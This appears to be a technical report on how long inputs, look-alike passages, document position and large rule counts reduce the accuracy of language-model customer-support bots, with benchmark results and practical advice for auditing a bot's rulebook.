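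Dilution cannot explain these losses, because masked tokens receive no attention weight. The remaining difference is the distance between the information and the question. Du and colleagues link the losses to a positional bias that models acquire in training. But distance cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama also lost accuracy when the information was next to the question. Both mechanisms probably contribute.

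The drops of 13.9% to 85% that the paper reports are a poor guide to larger models. With 30,000 blanks, GPT-4o lost 7 points on mathematics and nothing on the adding task, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on mathematics. The table also lists a 68-point drop for Claude on multiple choice, but its rows for Claude on two other tasks are identical. This looks like a copying error and makes the Claude figures hard to trust. The experiment shows convincingly that length alone can reduce accuracy, but not how much accuracy a company would lose with a current commercial model.

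*Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026), a more recent study, also used fairly small open models. It compares how much three of them gained from a piece of evidence inside a long text and in compact form. In the long text, the gain shrank sharply as the length increased. In compact form, two Qwen models recovered nearly all of it, so they understood the evidence but had trouble finding or using it in the long text. The third model, Gemma 3 12B, still had difficulty with the compact version.

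Du and colleagues also tested a remedy, recitation, which takes two calls to the model. In the first call, the model receives the full input and copies out everything relevant to the question. The second call contains only the copied text and the question. On mathematics problems with 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o's accuracy on questions that required combining several documents rose less, from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens and from 63.2% to 65.4% at 128,000.

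In a support bot, recitation suits questions whose answer depends on one or two passages. As with search, if the first call leaves out an exception, the second call cannot use it. The customer also has to wait for two replies. A simpler version tells the bot to quote the relevant rule before answering, in a single reply. This may well help, but the results from Du and colleagues are not evidence for it. Quoting puts the rule close to the answer but leaves the input as long as before, and they found losses even when the information was next to the question.

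### Passages that resemble the answer

The classic test of long inputs is the needle in a haystack. The tester hides one sentence, the needle, in a long text about something else and asks a question that the sentence answers. For *Context Rot* (2025), the search-software company Chroma made this test harder by adding difficulties like those in a company's documents. It tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, at eight input lengths and eleven needle positions. Chroma has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs cause trouble, but it published the code needed to repeat the tests.

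Chroma also varied the wording, writing eight needles for each question, some close to the question's phrasing and others only loosely related to it. On short inputs, the better models did well with all of them. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster for the loosely related needles. The question and needle stayed the same while the surrounding text grew, so the difficulty of matching them cannot explain the decline.

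A customer may ask to "get my money back" when the rule is under "cancellation charges". Even with all the documentation loaded, the model still has to connect the two phrases, and Chroma's results suggest that this gets harder as the input grows.

The second change was to add distractors. The question asked for the best writing advice that the speaker had received from a college classmate, and Chroma wrote four sentences that almost answered it. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the damage increased with the length of the input. Each distractor has a close equivalent in a product catalogue. Suppose a customer asks what it costs to cancel the Plus plan in its first year, and the correct amount is $25:

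| Chroma's distractor | Equivalent in the catalogue |
|---|---|
| Advice from a professor | Cancelling the Premium plan in its first year costs $40 |
| The worst advice from the classmate | Pausing the Plus plan in its first year costs $15 |
| Advice from a classmate in high school | Cancelling the Plus plan after its first year costs $10 |
| Advice that the speaker has since rejected | Until March, cancelling the Plus plan in its first year cost $30 |

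In one of the test texts, the second and third distractors appeared most often in wrong answers. That ranking comes from a single set of sentences and may not hold for other subjects. But the general problem applies to product documentation, which systematically produces look-alike passages. If a company sells ten tiers and describes each with the same template, every rule has nine near-copies that differ in a name and a number.

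Loading all the documentation puts all nine near-copies in the input for every question. Search may not exclude them, because a search for the ten most similar passages is likely to return them. It does remove unrelated text, but that text does less harm per token.

When Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were uncertain, they tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer based on a distractor. If the chatbot finds no answer, a company can pass the customer to a person. But a confident wrong answer can give a precise, official-sounding fee for the wrong plan, which neither the customer nor a hurried reviewer has reason to doubt.

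Look-alikes still made tasks harder for stronger models in 2026. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, Jain and Velingker (2026) gave models such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 a list of words about 128,000 tokens long. One task was to find a run of five consecutive words in alphabetical order. A harder version added eight decoy runs, each correct except for one swapped pair. Several commercial models did well on the basic tasks, but performance fell sharply as the researchers added difficulties of this kind. Performance also depended heavily on whether the decoys were clustered together or scattered through the list.

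Jain and Velingker also changed the question while leaving the answer the same. Most models did much worse when asked for all the matching runs than when asked for any one of them, even though the list contained only one. Opus did better. Similarly, a customer might ask a chatbot "Do you have a plan I can cancel for free?" or "Which of your plans can I cancel for free?" The second question requires the bot to check every plan, and a wrong answer may look complete.

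### Where the rule sits

Nelson Liu and colleagues named the best-known position effect in *Lost in the Middle* (2024). They placed the document containing the answer at different points among other documents and found that models answered most accurately when it was near the beginning or the end, making the graph of accuracy against position U-shaped. Moving the document to the middle could lower GPT-3.5's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

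Newer models show the same pattern, but it is much weaker. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 20 documents per question and measured the gap between each model's best and worst positions. In English, the gap was 6.8 points for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, but only 2.1 for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4. Since the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest of five scores, a small one would appear by chance even in a model with no position effect. The two DeepSeek models they tested had gaps of more than 6 points in Arabic, so a company that serves customers in several languages should test each language.

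The curve flattened further when the model reasoned at length before answering. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which reasoning had helped DeepSeek-V3.2. In 38% of them, the version without reasoning had failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in 28% it had cited supporting documents but missed the most relevant one. Reasoning may therefore help with look-alike passages as well as with position, although the customer waits longer and the company pays for more tokens.

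Twenty randomly chosen documents are an easier test than a complete rulebook. *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) reports a larger effect in real patient records. Across 2,196 questions and six model variants, accuracy peaked at 59.5% when the answer was 20 to 30% of the way through the record and fell to 37.6% when it was 70 to 80% of the way through. But average accuracy for the middle of the record was only 2 points lower than for the rest. Real records also contain different facts in different places, so the questions about some places may have been harder. The result suggests that accuracy can drop at particular places in a long file, but it gives little support to a general rule that accuracy is worse in the middle.

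In the comparison of long and compact evidence, however, all three models made the best use of evidence in the last tenth of the input. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) concludes from earlier research that large models reading natural text usually do better near the end than near the beginning, but it also describes a case where the reverse is true. Chroma tried eleven positions in its basic needle task and found that position had no notable effect. A builder cannot assume that a model follows any of these patterns without testing it.

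In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) argues from theory that the U exists before training begins. In these models, a token can draw only on the tokens before it. The first tokens feed into all the later ones at every layer, so their information reaches the end of the input by a huge number of routes. The last tokens benefit from residual connections, which copy information directly from one layer to the next. Tokens in the middle have neither advantage. Assuming that attention starts out spread evenly, Chowdhury calculates that the influence of the middle is on the order of 1/(H − 1)!, where H is the number of layers, or 1 in 362,880 for ten layers.

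Chowdhury also finds the dip in trained networks but does not claim that it is insurmountable, and the nearly flat curves of large reasoning models suggest that it can be overcome. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites research that instead attributes the U-shaped curve to training that rewards models for looking things up. More important in practice, it also cites a finding that when a search system supplies the passages, distracting ones also land in the favoured positions, and the overall effect of position becomes marginal. Moving an important rule to the end of the input may therefore make the model more likely to use it, but any other text moved there gains the same advantage.

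### How much newer models have improved

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. Overall scores were on average 24.3% lower for the full range than for lengths up to 128,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest drop, 8.5%, while GLM-4.7 without reasoning dropped 60.5%.

Both scores are averages over a range of lengths, so they do not compare performance at exactly 128,000 tokens with performance at a million. The averages are weighted by the number of tokens each part of the range spans, so lengths above 128,000 get about 88% of the weight in the wider range. One of the score's three components comes from fixed-length tests and cannot change between the two ranges, so the overall score understates the decline in the other two. However, the test software cut out the middle of any input that exceeded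 a model's window, so part of a large drop may come from missing text.

The drop also depended on the task. Identifying relevant passages among many others is probably the ATLAS task most like answering from a fully loaded rulebook, and GPT-5.2's score on it fell from 74.9 to 30.5 when the range widened. The same model scored 98.0 over the full range on learning to classify from a long list of examples. A company that chose the model for its excellent result on one long-input test could find that it does much worse on another.

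The newest models are far better at finding things. The developer Simon Willison reports that in OpenAI's eight-needle test, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on inputs of 512,000 to a million. This type of test is harder than the classic one because the needles resemble one another. As Mai and Attia explain in *HELM Long Context*, a long artificial conversation contains several identical requests, such as one for a poem about tapirs, and the model has to reproduce, say, the second poem. GPT-6 Astra can therefore usually pick the right one of eight similar items from an input larger than most companies' documentation.

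Models still do worse on multi-step tasks as the input gets longer. In one test, the model receives a long list of connections between points and has to trace which points it can reach. Claude Mythos 5, the model underlying Claude Fable 5, scored 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. These figures are from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, as reported by Agentpedia, a site about AI coding tools. As Chroma points out, a longer input in this test also contains a larger network to trace, so not all of the drop comes from length. There appears to be no comparable public score for Gemini 4.

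*VELD-QA* (2026) offers the best recent evidence for full loading. It compares three ways of answering questions about long documents: reading every page, reading three pages selected by a search, and reading only the pages with the answer. Three of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, did better with every page than with the three from the search, by 2.8 to 4.3 points. Their gain was 5 to 8 points for documents of up to 100 pages and 1.6 to 3.5 points for longer ones. GPT-5.5 did about equally well either way, and the other five models did worse with every page, by 3.4 to 13.3 points.

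So with a current leading model and a manual of under 100 pages, full loading may now be the better choice for answering single questions. The search returned only three pages, however, and a bot that could search repeatedly might close the gap. Even the best scores with every page loaded were 2.3 to 4.8 points below those with only the right pages, so the extra text still hurt performance. Each question also had a single answer, unlike the simulated bank's multi-step tasks, on which full loading halved GPT-5.2's success rate.

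### Why a perfect needle score does not settle the matter

A perfect needle score shows that a model can find a sentence and repeat it. In the classic test, the question and the needle share most of their words, nothing else in the text resembles the needle, and the needle is the answer. Support questions often have none of these properties. For example, a customer writes "it came smashed", but the rule is under "damage in transit". The documents contain separate rules for each type of product, and after finding the right one, the bot must still work out whether the delivery date allows a claim.

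A less obvious connection between question and needle makes the test much harder. Chroma describes an example from the NoLiMa benchmark in which the question is which character has been to Helsinki. In the needle, Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. Company documents contain many such gaps; for example, a rule about "perishable goods" may be the one that applies to a bunch of flowers.

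A model can recall a text perfectly and still be unable to use it. In the clearest case, Llama recited problems nearly flawlessly and then got them wrong. Newer models show a similar gap on harder tasks. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens and distinguished between recall, tracking a changing state and learning a pattern from many observations. In one state-tracking task, the model reads a long series of swaps between cups and must work out where the balls end up. Another describes coins moving between piles, and a third gives the model the original version of some software and all later changes, then asks for a few lines of the final version.

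At 512,000 tokens, leading commercial models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 had almost perfect recall. But when they had to track cups, coins or a simulated stock market, they often did no better than simple guessing strategies. Across the models and tasks in *LEAPS*, performance dropped by as much as 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, while recall stayed fairly steady. In tracking tasks, each answer depends on every earlier step, so one missed swap can make the answer wrong.

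A support bot also has to keep track of changes during a conversation. A customer orders two items, cancels one, changes the delivery address and then asks what she will pay. If the bot overlooks the cancellation, it can quote every price correctly and still give the wrong total. But she makes three changes, not thousands, and the bot can look up the current order in the order system. Yen and colleagues also told the models not to rely on computer code, a restriction that a company has no reason to impose. *LEAPS* therefore exaggerates the difficulty of an ordinary conversation, but it does test whether a model can keep track of changes, which recall scores don't measure.

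Reasoning nearly removed the position effect for Li and colleagues, but it did not reliably help in *LEAPS*. Some models used all their tokens listing the swaps one by one and never reached an answer. The *LEAPS* tasks require a very long calculation, whereas choosing between twenty documents takes a short comparison. A support bot needs short comparisons much more often, so reasoning is worth trying.

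### Arranging the documents

Prompt caching requires unchanging text to come first, while several position results favour the end of the input. A builder can satisfy both by putting the reference documents first, the most important rules after them and the conversation last. The documents and rules are identical in every conversation, so the provider can cache them together.

After 40 conversation turns of 250 tokens each, 10,000 tokens separate the rules from the newest message. The software can then repeat one or two critical rules just before the reply, which adds a few dozen new tokens per turn. *MGAL* (2026), a test in which models fill in blanks in long texts, offers some support for this. Models omitted more blanks at the beginning of the text, and moving the instructions reduced the omissions there.

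A builder can easily test whether page order matters for a given bot by asking 20 questions three times each, with the page that contains the answer near the beginning, in the middle and at the end of the documents. If the answers do not change, the builder can use whatever order is easiest to maintain.

Duplicates deserve more attention than order. An exact copy of a correct rule is harmless at first. In the toy example, a second token scoring 10 would raise the combined weight of the matching tokens among 200,000 others from 0.10 to 0.18. But if somebody later changes the fee on the website and forgets the PDF, the old copy matches the question as well as the new one and gives the wrong amount. Superseded policies, expired promotions and pages for other countries should therefore be removed from the knowledge base. Adding a note that a rule no longer applies still leaves a look-alike in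 the input, as with Chroma's fourth distractor.

Some look-alike passages have to stay because the company sells ten tiers, so each rule should contain everything that distinguishes it from the others. "Plus plan, cancellation in the first year: $25" is safer than "Cancellation: $25" under a heading two pages earlier. It also helps to include the customers' own words, such as "getting your money back" on the page about cancellation charges. Both suggestions follow from Chroma's results, although Chroma did not test them on a catalogue. If the company knows the customer's plan, the software can leave out the pages for the other nine unless the customer asks about switching.

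Cutting unrelated text is the lowest priority because it helps least per token removed. Halving the 200,000 irrelevant tokens in the toy example raises the relevant token's weight only from 0.10 to 0.18. But press releases, legal boilerplate and installation guides for discontinued products rarely help a support bot, and removing them takes only the time needed to decide.

### Recognising the faults in transcripts

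The faults leave different traces in a bot's conversations, and each suggests a quick check:

| What the transcript shows | Likely fault | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A precise but wrong figure that belongs to another tier, period or version | A look-alike passage | Search the documents for the wrong figure, remove that passage and ask again |
| A vague answer, or a claim that no information is available, although the rule is in the documents | The rule is lost among other text | Ask again with only the relevant page loaded |
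| Correct answers when customers use the company's term and wrong ones when they use everyday words | A weak match between question and passage | Repeat the question with the company's term |
| Repeated errors about the same few documents, however customers phrase the question | Position | Move those documents and ask again |
| A correct quotation of the rule followed by an answer that contradicts it | Trouble using the rule in a long input | Give the model only the quoted rule and the question |
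| An answer based on an order, address or plan that the customer has since changed | Lost track of the conversation's state | Put the current details in the newest message and ask again |

Each check should run several times, with and without the change. Errors caused by look-alike passages are the easiest to confirm, because the wrong figure appears word for word in the company's own files. If the wrong figure isn't in any of them, rearranging the documents is unlikely to fix the error.

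## How many rules a prompt can hold before some are dropped

A model that can find any rule in a long document may still fail to follow all the rules that apply to one reply. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested both abilities in five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open Qwen models. Recall was nearly perfect up to somewhere between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, depending on the model. But when the models had to follow 80 rules at once, only 4 of 800 answers followed all of them.

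### Recall and rule-following in the same models

To test recall, Eliav generated an encyclopedia of 8,780 fictional star systems, guilds and creatures, so the answers could not be in any model's training data. The text came in four formats: plain lines, prose, tables and markdown (a simple markup for headings and lists). Some questions asked for a fact in the text. Others asked whether a false claim was true, or asked for something that wasn't in the text.

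Up to 64,000 tokens, every model answered at least 98% of the ordinary questions correctly in every format. At 128,000 tokens, Haiku scored 82 to 87% with three of the formats but only 38% with plain lines. Only Sonnet 5 and Gemini Flash could accept 512,000 tokens, and at that length Sonnet 5 scored 67 to 87% and Gemini Flash 93 to 100%. No format was best throughout.

In 5,760 attempts, no model made up an answer about a missing fact, but declining to answer counted as correct, so a model that declined every question would have had a perfect score. The models declined more as the text grew. When a question contained a false fact, Haiku refused to answer 70% of the time at 64,000 tokens and 90% at 128,000, up from zero at 2,000. Sonnet 5's refusal rate rose from 15% to 79% over the full range. Gemini Flash refused 35% of the time at 256,000 tokens and 25% at 512,000. The models agreed with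 the false fact at most 8.3% of the time in any combination of model, length and format.

Haiku's result at 64,000 tokens matters most for a support bot, because Haiku could still find nearly every fact at that length when asked directly. If a customer asks "The fee is $15, isn't it?", the bot might say that no information is available, even though it would have answered "$25" if asked what the fee is. A company that monitors its bot only for wrong answers would miss these failures.

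In the other experiment, the models wrote a short essay while following between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules were always present: a range for the word count, an exact number of paragraphs, a required first word, a required closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. Each of the others named a word to include or avoid. Software checked every rule, so no person or model had to judge the essays. The table shows the percentage of essays that followed all the rules. Each percentage is based on 160 essays.

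| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94 | 75 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92 | 83 | 31 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 | 59 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 73 | 45 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 59 | 35 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

Changing how the rules were presented did not prevent the collapse. Eliav wrote the rules in the same four formats and put them in either the system prompt or the user's message. With 160 rules, moving them to the user's message raised the share that Haiku followed by 6.6 points and lowered Gemini Flash's by 8.7. Markdown was not reliably better than plain text. Gemini Flash did much worse when 40 or more rules were written as prose or a table, often because it returned a fragment of its own rule-checking instead of an essay. Format and placement are worth testing for a particular model, but they won't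 make an 80-rule prompt reliable.

An essay fails this test if it omits one word out of 80, so a model can score zero even if it follows most of the rules. How much a failure matters to a company depends on which rule the bot dropped. Nothing in the reply marks the omission, so a reader without the rules at hand will see only a competent essay.

Other researchers had already found the same kind of decline. In IFScale, a 2025 test by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, models had to write a business report that included every word on a list of 10 to 500 words. The best of 20 models included 68% of the words when there were 500, according to the review of earlier work in Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026). When the list was long, most errors were omissions. With 150 to 200 words, the models were noticeably more likely to leave out those near the end of the list.

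### The arithmetic of keeping every rule

The chances of keeping separate rules multiply, as with the three parts of the refund answer. If a model keeps each rule with probability p, and keeping one has no effect on the others, it keeps all N rules with probability p^N:

| Rules (N) | p = 99.9% | p = 99% | p = 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.5% | 95% | 86% |
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 20 | 98% | 82% | 54% |
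| 40 | 96% | 67% | 30% |
| 80 | 92% | 45% | 9% |

A model that follows each rule 99% of the time will still break at least one of 80 rules in more than half its replies. To follow all 80 in 90% of replies, it would need to follow each rule about 99.87% of the time.

The formula also assumes that p stays the same as the company adds rules, and this assumption causes its largest error. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten rules that software had checked for compatibility. GPT-4o followed a single rule 94% of the time. If that rate held, it would follow all ten rules 54% of the time (0.94 to the tenth power), but it did so only 21% of the time. With ten rules present, its success rate per rule fell to 85%, and 0.85 to the tenth power is 20%, close to the observed result.

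Across the six models in this analysis, multiplying the success rates of ten rules tested separately gave an estimate of how often a model would follow all ten that was off by 34 percentage points on average. The error fell to 2 points when each rule's rate was measured with all ten in the prompt. A builder who tests each new rule by itself will therefore overestimate how well the complete prompt works.

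Eliav's figures show a similar acceleration. Going from 10 to 20 rules cut Sonnet 5's share of perfect essays by a fifth. The share fell to 24% with 40 rules and zero with 80. If every further ten rules had cut it by another fifth, it would have been 48% with 40 rules and 20% with 80.

One possible reason is that a longer list leaves less attention for each rule. Another is that rules about the same text interfere with each other even when they are compatible. Harada and colleagues also tested style rules for computer programs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to a line-length limit 97% of the time when that was the only rule, and 2% of the time when there were five others. Kutomanov points out that we cannot tell from such results how much of the drop comes from the model's limits and how much from the task becoming harder.

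Kutomanov designed rules that cannot interfere with each other. Each is an instruction to replace one word with another in a meaningless string of words. GPT-4o mini made 95% of the replacements correctly with up to about 37 rules, or about 18 when every word in the text needed replacing. So the number of rules matters even when none of them conflict. GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, so these counts are weak evidence of how many rules a current one can handle.

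Rule failures within a single reply may be more independent than one would expect. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models with up to 12 compatible rules per reply. Breaking one rule made a model only slightly more likely to break another. The main exceptions were rules that depended on the same feature of the text. For instance, a reply with the wrong number of sentences broke every rule that relied on the sentence count.

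The limits in this test were much lower than Eliav's. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, gave perfect replies less than half the time at seven rules, and 12 of the 15 models fell below half at three or fewer. The rules were harder, though. Some required every sentence to be longer than the last or banned a letter. Some models also ran out of output tokens. When Vasileva raised the output limit for Claude Opus 4.7 from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, the model rose from tenth place to second.

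There is therefore no single number of rules that a prompt can hold. In Vasileva's test, compliance held up well as the list grew for rules that a model can satisfy with one choice, such as including or avoiding a word. It fell fastest for rules that required counting or tracking throughout the reply. By analogy, a model given many rules should follow "Mention the $25 fee" more reliably than "Use no more than 20 words in any sentence".

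### When one rule breaks another

The simple formula also fails when rules conflict. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, drew between one and 20 rules at random from a pool of 22 and asked three models for everyday advice. With one rule, each model followed it about 96% of the time. With 20, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of the rules, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%. These are shares of individual rules, so the share of replies that followed all 20 would be much lower.

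In one example, GPT-5-mini had eight rules to follow and broke four. It mentioned a year, used the word "therefore", stayed under 50 words and returned its answer as JSON, a format that software can read. But it did not include a closing line beginning "Summary:", a heading for assumptions or a title of ten words or fewer, and it used a capital letter although the rules required lower case throughout. No error message appeared, and software receiving the reply would have accepted it as valid JSON.

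Anand and Chattaraj attribute all four failures to the choice of JSON, but their list of impossible pairs includes only the summary line and the heading. JSON can be written in lower case, and its first line can be short, so a different layout could have kept the other two rules. When repairing a prompt, a company can resolve an awkward combination with a better layout, but it has to give up a rule if the combination is impossible.

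Sonnet 4.6 always kept the rule "exactly five bullets" when that was the only rule, and it always included a section on assumptions when that was the only rule. When given both rules, it never satisfied both, although it could have done so by using two of the five bullets for the assumptions. A support bot faces a similar difficulty if it may use at most three sentences but has to name a fee, confirm a cancellation, include a required refund sentence and offer further help.

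The random choice of rules makes the decline look steeper than it would for a carefully written prompt. Fifteen of the 231 possible pairs of rules were impossible to satisfy together, such as "at most 50 words" and "at least 150 words". A prompt with 20 of the 22 rules contained about 12 of these pairs on average, and even a perfect model could have kept at most 18 of the 20.

But conflicts alone cannot explain the results. GPT-5-mini had the steepest decline but the fewest conflicting pairs, 36 against 41 for Sonnet and 48 for Gemini. For this model, the number of rules seems to have mattered more than the conflicts between them. The ranking also changed with the task. On programming problems with 20 rules, GPT-5-mini followed 44% of the rules, about the same as Sonnet, and Gemini came last with 34%.

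### What rewriting and checking can recover

Anand and Chattaraj also tested a remedy that a company pays for only once. Before the bot goes into use, Sonnet 4.6 rewrites the bot's rules as a numbered checklist. It groups the rules by type, merges those that overlap and states which takes priority when two conflict. The checklist ends with a reminder to verify every item.

Across lists of 8 to 20 rules, the rewritten version raised the share of rules followed by 11 points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 points for Gemini. Sonnet itself did 1.2 points worse, a difference small enough to be chance. Adding words or changing the order hardly helped the two weaker models, so the gain came from the rewriting. The pattern was similar in a smaller test with nine models and 20 rules, where Claude Haiku gained 9 points, GPT-5.5 gained 4 and Claude Opus lost 2.

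Even with the rewritten prompt, GPT-5-mini followed only about a third of 20 rules. The baseline was also a disorderly list rather than a competently written prompt, so a company whose prompt is already in good order should expect a smaller gain. Still, the method is easy enough to try on any bot that uses a small model.

Other remedies, applied to each reply, have had modest results. Vasileva found that telling models to plan before writing did not consistently increase the number of rules they could handle. Having them check and revise their answer, or making five attempts and keeping one that passed, allowed only one or two more rules. The five attempts helped much less than independent attempts would have, because a model tended to repeat the same mistake. In a similar test, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, had Llama 3.3 70B produce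 five revisions of each draft, then called the model again to choose the best. With ten rules in the prompt, this raised the share it followed from 66% to 70%.

### From essay rules to support rules

Every rule in the essay tests applies to every reply, but most rules in a support rulebook apply only in certain situations. The instruction about damaged parcels, for example, is irrelevant to a customer who has forgotten her password. A bot with 80 rules may therefore have to apply only six of them in a given reply, which is a much easier task than Eliav's.

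But the bot has to work out which six rules apply. *Test, then Route* (2026) breaks a conditional rule into a test and two possible actions. Its examples include "If the user mentions a refund, route to billing; else to support." The model can fail by misjudging the test or by carrying out the action badly. It can also use a rule that doesn't apply, such as by quoting a cancellation fee to someone who only wants to change an address.

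The formula can take account of this. Let m be the number of rules that apply, a the probability of keeping each of these, and b the probability of correctly leaving each of the others alone. If the failures are independent, the probability of getting everything right is:

a^m × b^(N − m)

With 80 rules, six of which apply, and a = 97%, the bot gets everything right 77% of the time if b is 99.9%, compared with 9% if all 80 rules applied. If b is only 99%, it gets everything right 40% of the time. The inactive rules can therefore cause more errors than the active ones because there are so many more of them. These values are illustrative, and no public test appears to have measured b for a support bot.

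The best evidence from real system prompts comes from *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which collected the prompts of 50 AI applications, including the coding assistant Cursor, and paired them with user requests. The inputs contained 11.9 rules on average. GPT-4o followed 58% of the plain rules but only 35% of the conditional rules that applied. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 56% and 41%. No model followed all the rules in more than 27.2% of cases, and for inputs longer than 6,000 words, the share was close to zero.

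To find out why the model broke conditional rules, Qi and colleagues removed the condition from each broken rule and made the action compulsory. The model then succeeded in more than 30% of cases, so in those it had been able to perform the action but had misjudged whether the rule applied. A clearer condition alone would not have fixed the other cases.

These models are now old, and few studies from 2026 directly replace the tests run on them. *Harness-IF* (2026) includes conditional rules, but it tests coding assistants. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested marketing emails, memos and FAQ entries, with up to 20 business rules per prompt on tone, length and unsupported claims. How well models followed the rules depended on the rules' type, number and position in the list, and the effect of position differed between models. As in the essay tests,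 though, every rule applied to every text.

*RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly how well models choose between rules. Its introductory example is a refund policy under which customers can return items within seven days, opened items do not qualify, and defective items still do. The test has 96 scenarios, each built around five rules with added conditions, exceptions or priorities. The best of 11 models earned 54% of the available points when all five rules came from one kind of document and 50% when they came from several. Models missed relevant rules, misapplied others and lost track of how one decision affected the next.

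The grading also covered the reasoning in the answers, so the scores are not success rates. Yu and colleagues complicated each rule in five rounds, which probably made it more convoluted than an ordinary returns policy. The result still suggests that a model can make the wrong decision even when few rules apply, if those rules depend on one another.

Some realistic tests give a better impression of current models. Kutomanov describes AdvancedIF, a set of 1,645 expert-written dialogues with up to 20 criteria each. GPT-5 met every criterion in 77.9% of them, though the exact figure is uncertain because the language model that graded the answers did not always agree with the experts. Sonnet 5 and Gemini Flash scored similarly, 75% and 83%, with 20 essay rules, but the two tests are hard to compare. In AdvancedIF, 20 criteria was the maximum, and 15 of Eliav's 20 rules only required including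 or avoiding a particular word.

The experiments support the claim that adding rules makes a bot less reliable, but they do not show that an 80-rule support prompt will fail on every message. Eliav, Vasileva, and Anand and Chattaraj did not test the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which may follow more rules reliably. A company needs to count the rules that apply to its own conversations.

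### Auditing a rulebook

The first step is to collect the rules in one place and split them into single requirements. "Confirm the customer's identity, state the fee and include the refund sentence" is three rules, even if it is on one line. The entry for a conditional rule should state what triggers it and what the bot must then do. The collection should include instructions hidden in product pages, old emails and examples, because the model receives those too if the company loads them.

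Some rules may not be in any document. In the bot-building test by Shi and colleagues, one simulated client, the head of customer support at an online shop, gives the developer case transcripts, email archives, website captures and slide decks instead of a rulebook. A few rules exist only in her head, and where the records contradict each other, the developer has to ask her which version is current. Anyone auditing a real company will probably need to have the same conversation with whoever approves refunds.

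A team can then take about 50 real conversations and mark every rule in each as passed, failed or not applicable, the three verdicts that *Harness-IF* uses. The number of applicable rules per reply is more informative than the length of the rulebook. Software should do the marking wherever it can check the rule. When Harada and colleagues had GPT-4o judge replies against ten rules, it rated 66% perfect, but a program found that only 21% were.

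Eliav recommends redesigning a prompt when it reaches roughly 40 rules. That is too late for a company with strict requirements, since even with ten rules, none of the five models followed all of them in at least 95% of essays. If many replies have to satisfy more than about ten rules, it makes sense to cut some, or to have software give the model only the rules for the current step.

Merging comes next, and it has to remove requirements, not just lines. Joining three rules with semicolons leaves the model with as much to do as before. The shop with the $25 cancellation fee might make these changes:

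| Existing rules | Problem | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep replies short." "Use at most 80 words." "Never write more than two paragraphs." | Three limits with one purpose | "Use at most 80 words, not counting required sentences." |
| "Be open about charges." "Tell customers about the $25 fee." | The first adds nothing here, and the second has no condition | "If the customer cancels after dispatch, state the $25 fee." |
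| "Refund items within 7 days." "Do not refund opened items." "Refund defective items." | They disagree about an opened, defective item | "Within 7 days, refund items that are unopened or defective." |

The last replacement requires a decision from the company, because the original rules are unclear about whether a customer can return a defective item after eight days. Neither a person nor a model can find the answer by reading them more carefully.

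Contradictions take longer to find as rules are added, because the number of pairs to compare grows much faster than the number of rules. Ten rules form 45 pairs, and 80 form 3,160. Grouping the rules by what they control, such as the length of the reply, its format, the amount of a refund or who may receive one, and comparing them within each group is more practical than checking every pair. Rules in different groups can still conflict, as a word limit might with a long legal disclosure, so the company should also compare every format or length rule with every required sentence.

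Elder and colleagues offer an automated check that gives the model two rules at a time, generates several replies and counts how many break at least one rule. A builder can repeat the check whenever someone proposes a new rule. A high count may mean that the two rules conflict or that one of them is difficult by itself, so it helps to test each alone too. In their data, the average conflict per pair hardly changed as lists grew from two rules to ten. Longer lists contained more conflict because they contained more pairs.

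For every remaining conflict, someone has to decide which rule takes precedence. It is safest to write that decision into the rule itself, as in "unopened or defective". A general instruction such as "specific rules override general ones" gives the model another judgement to make. About a quarter of the inputs in *AGENTIF* contained rules about other rules, and models did worst when such a rule required them to follow only one of several. If the bot cannot follow two rules together, the company has to drop one, because a note on priority only determines which one the bot will break.

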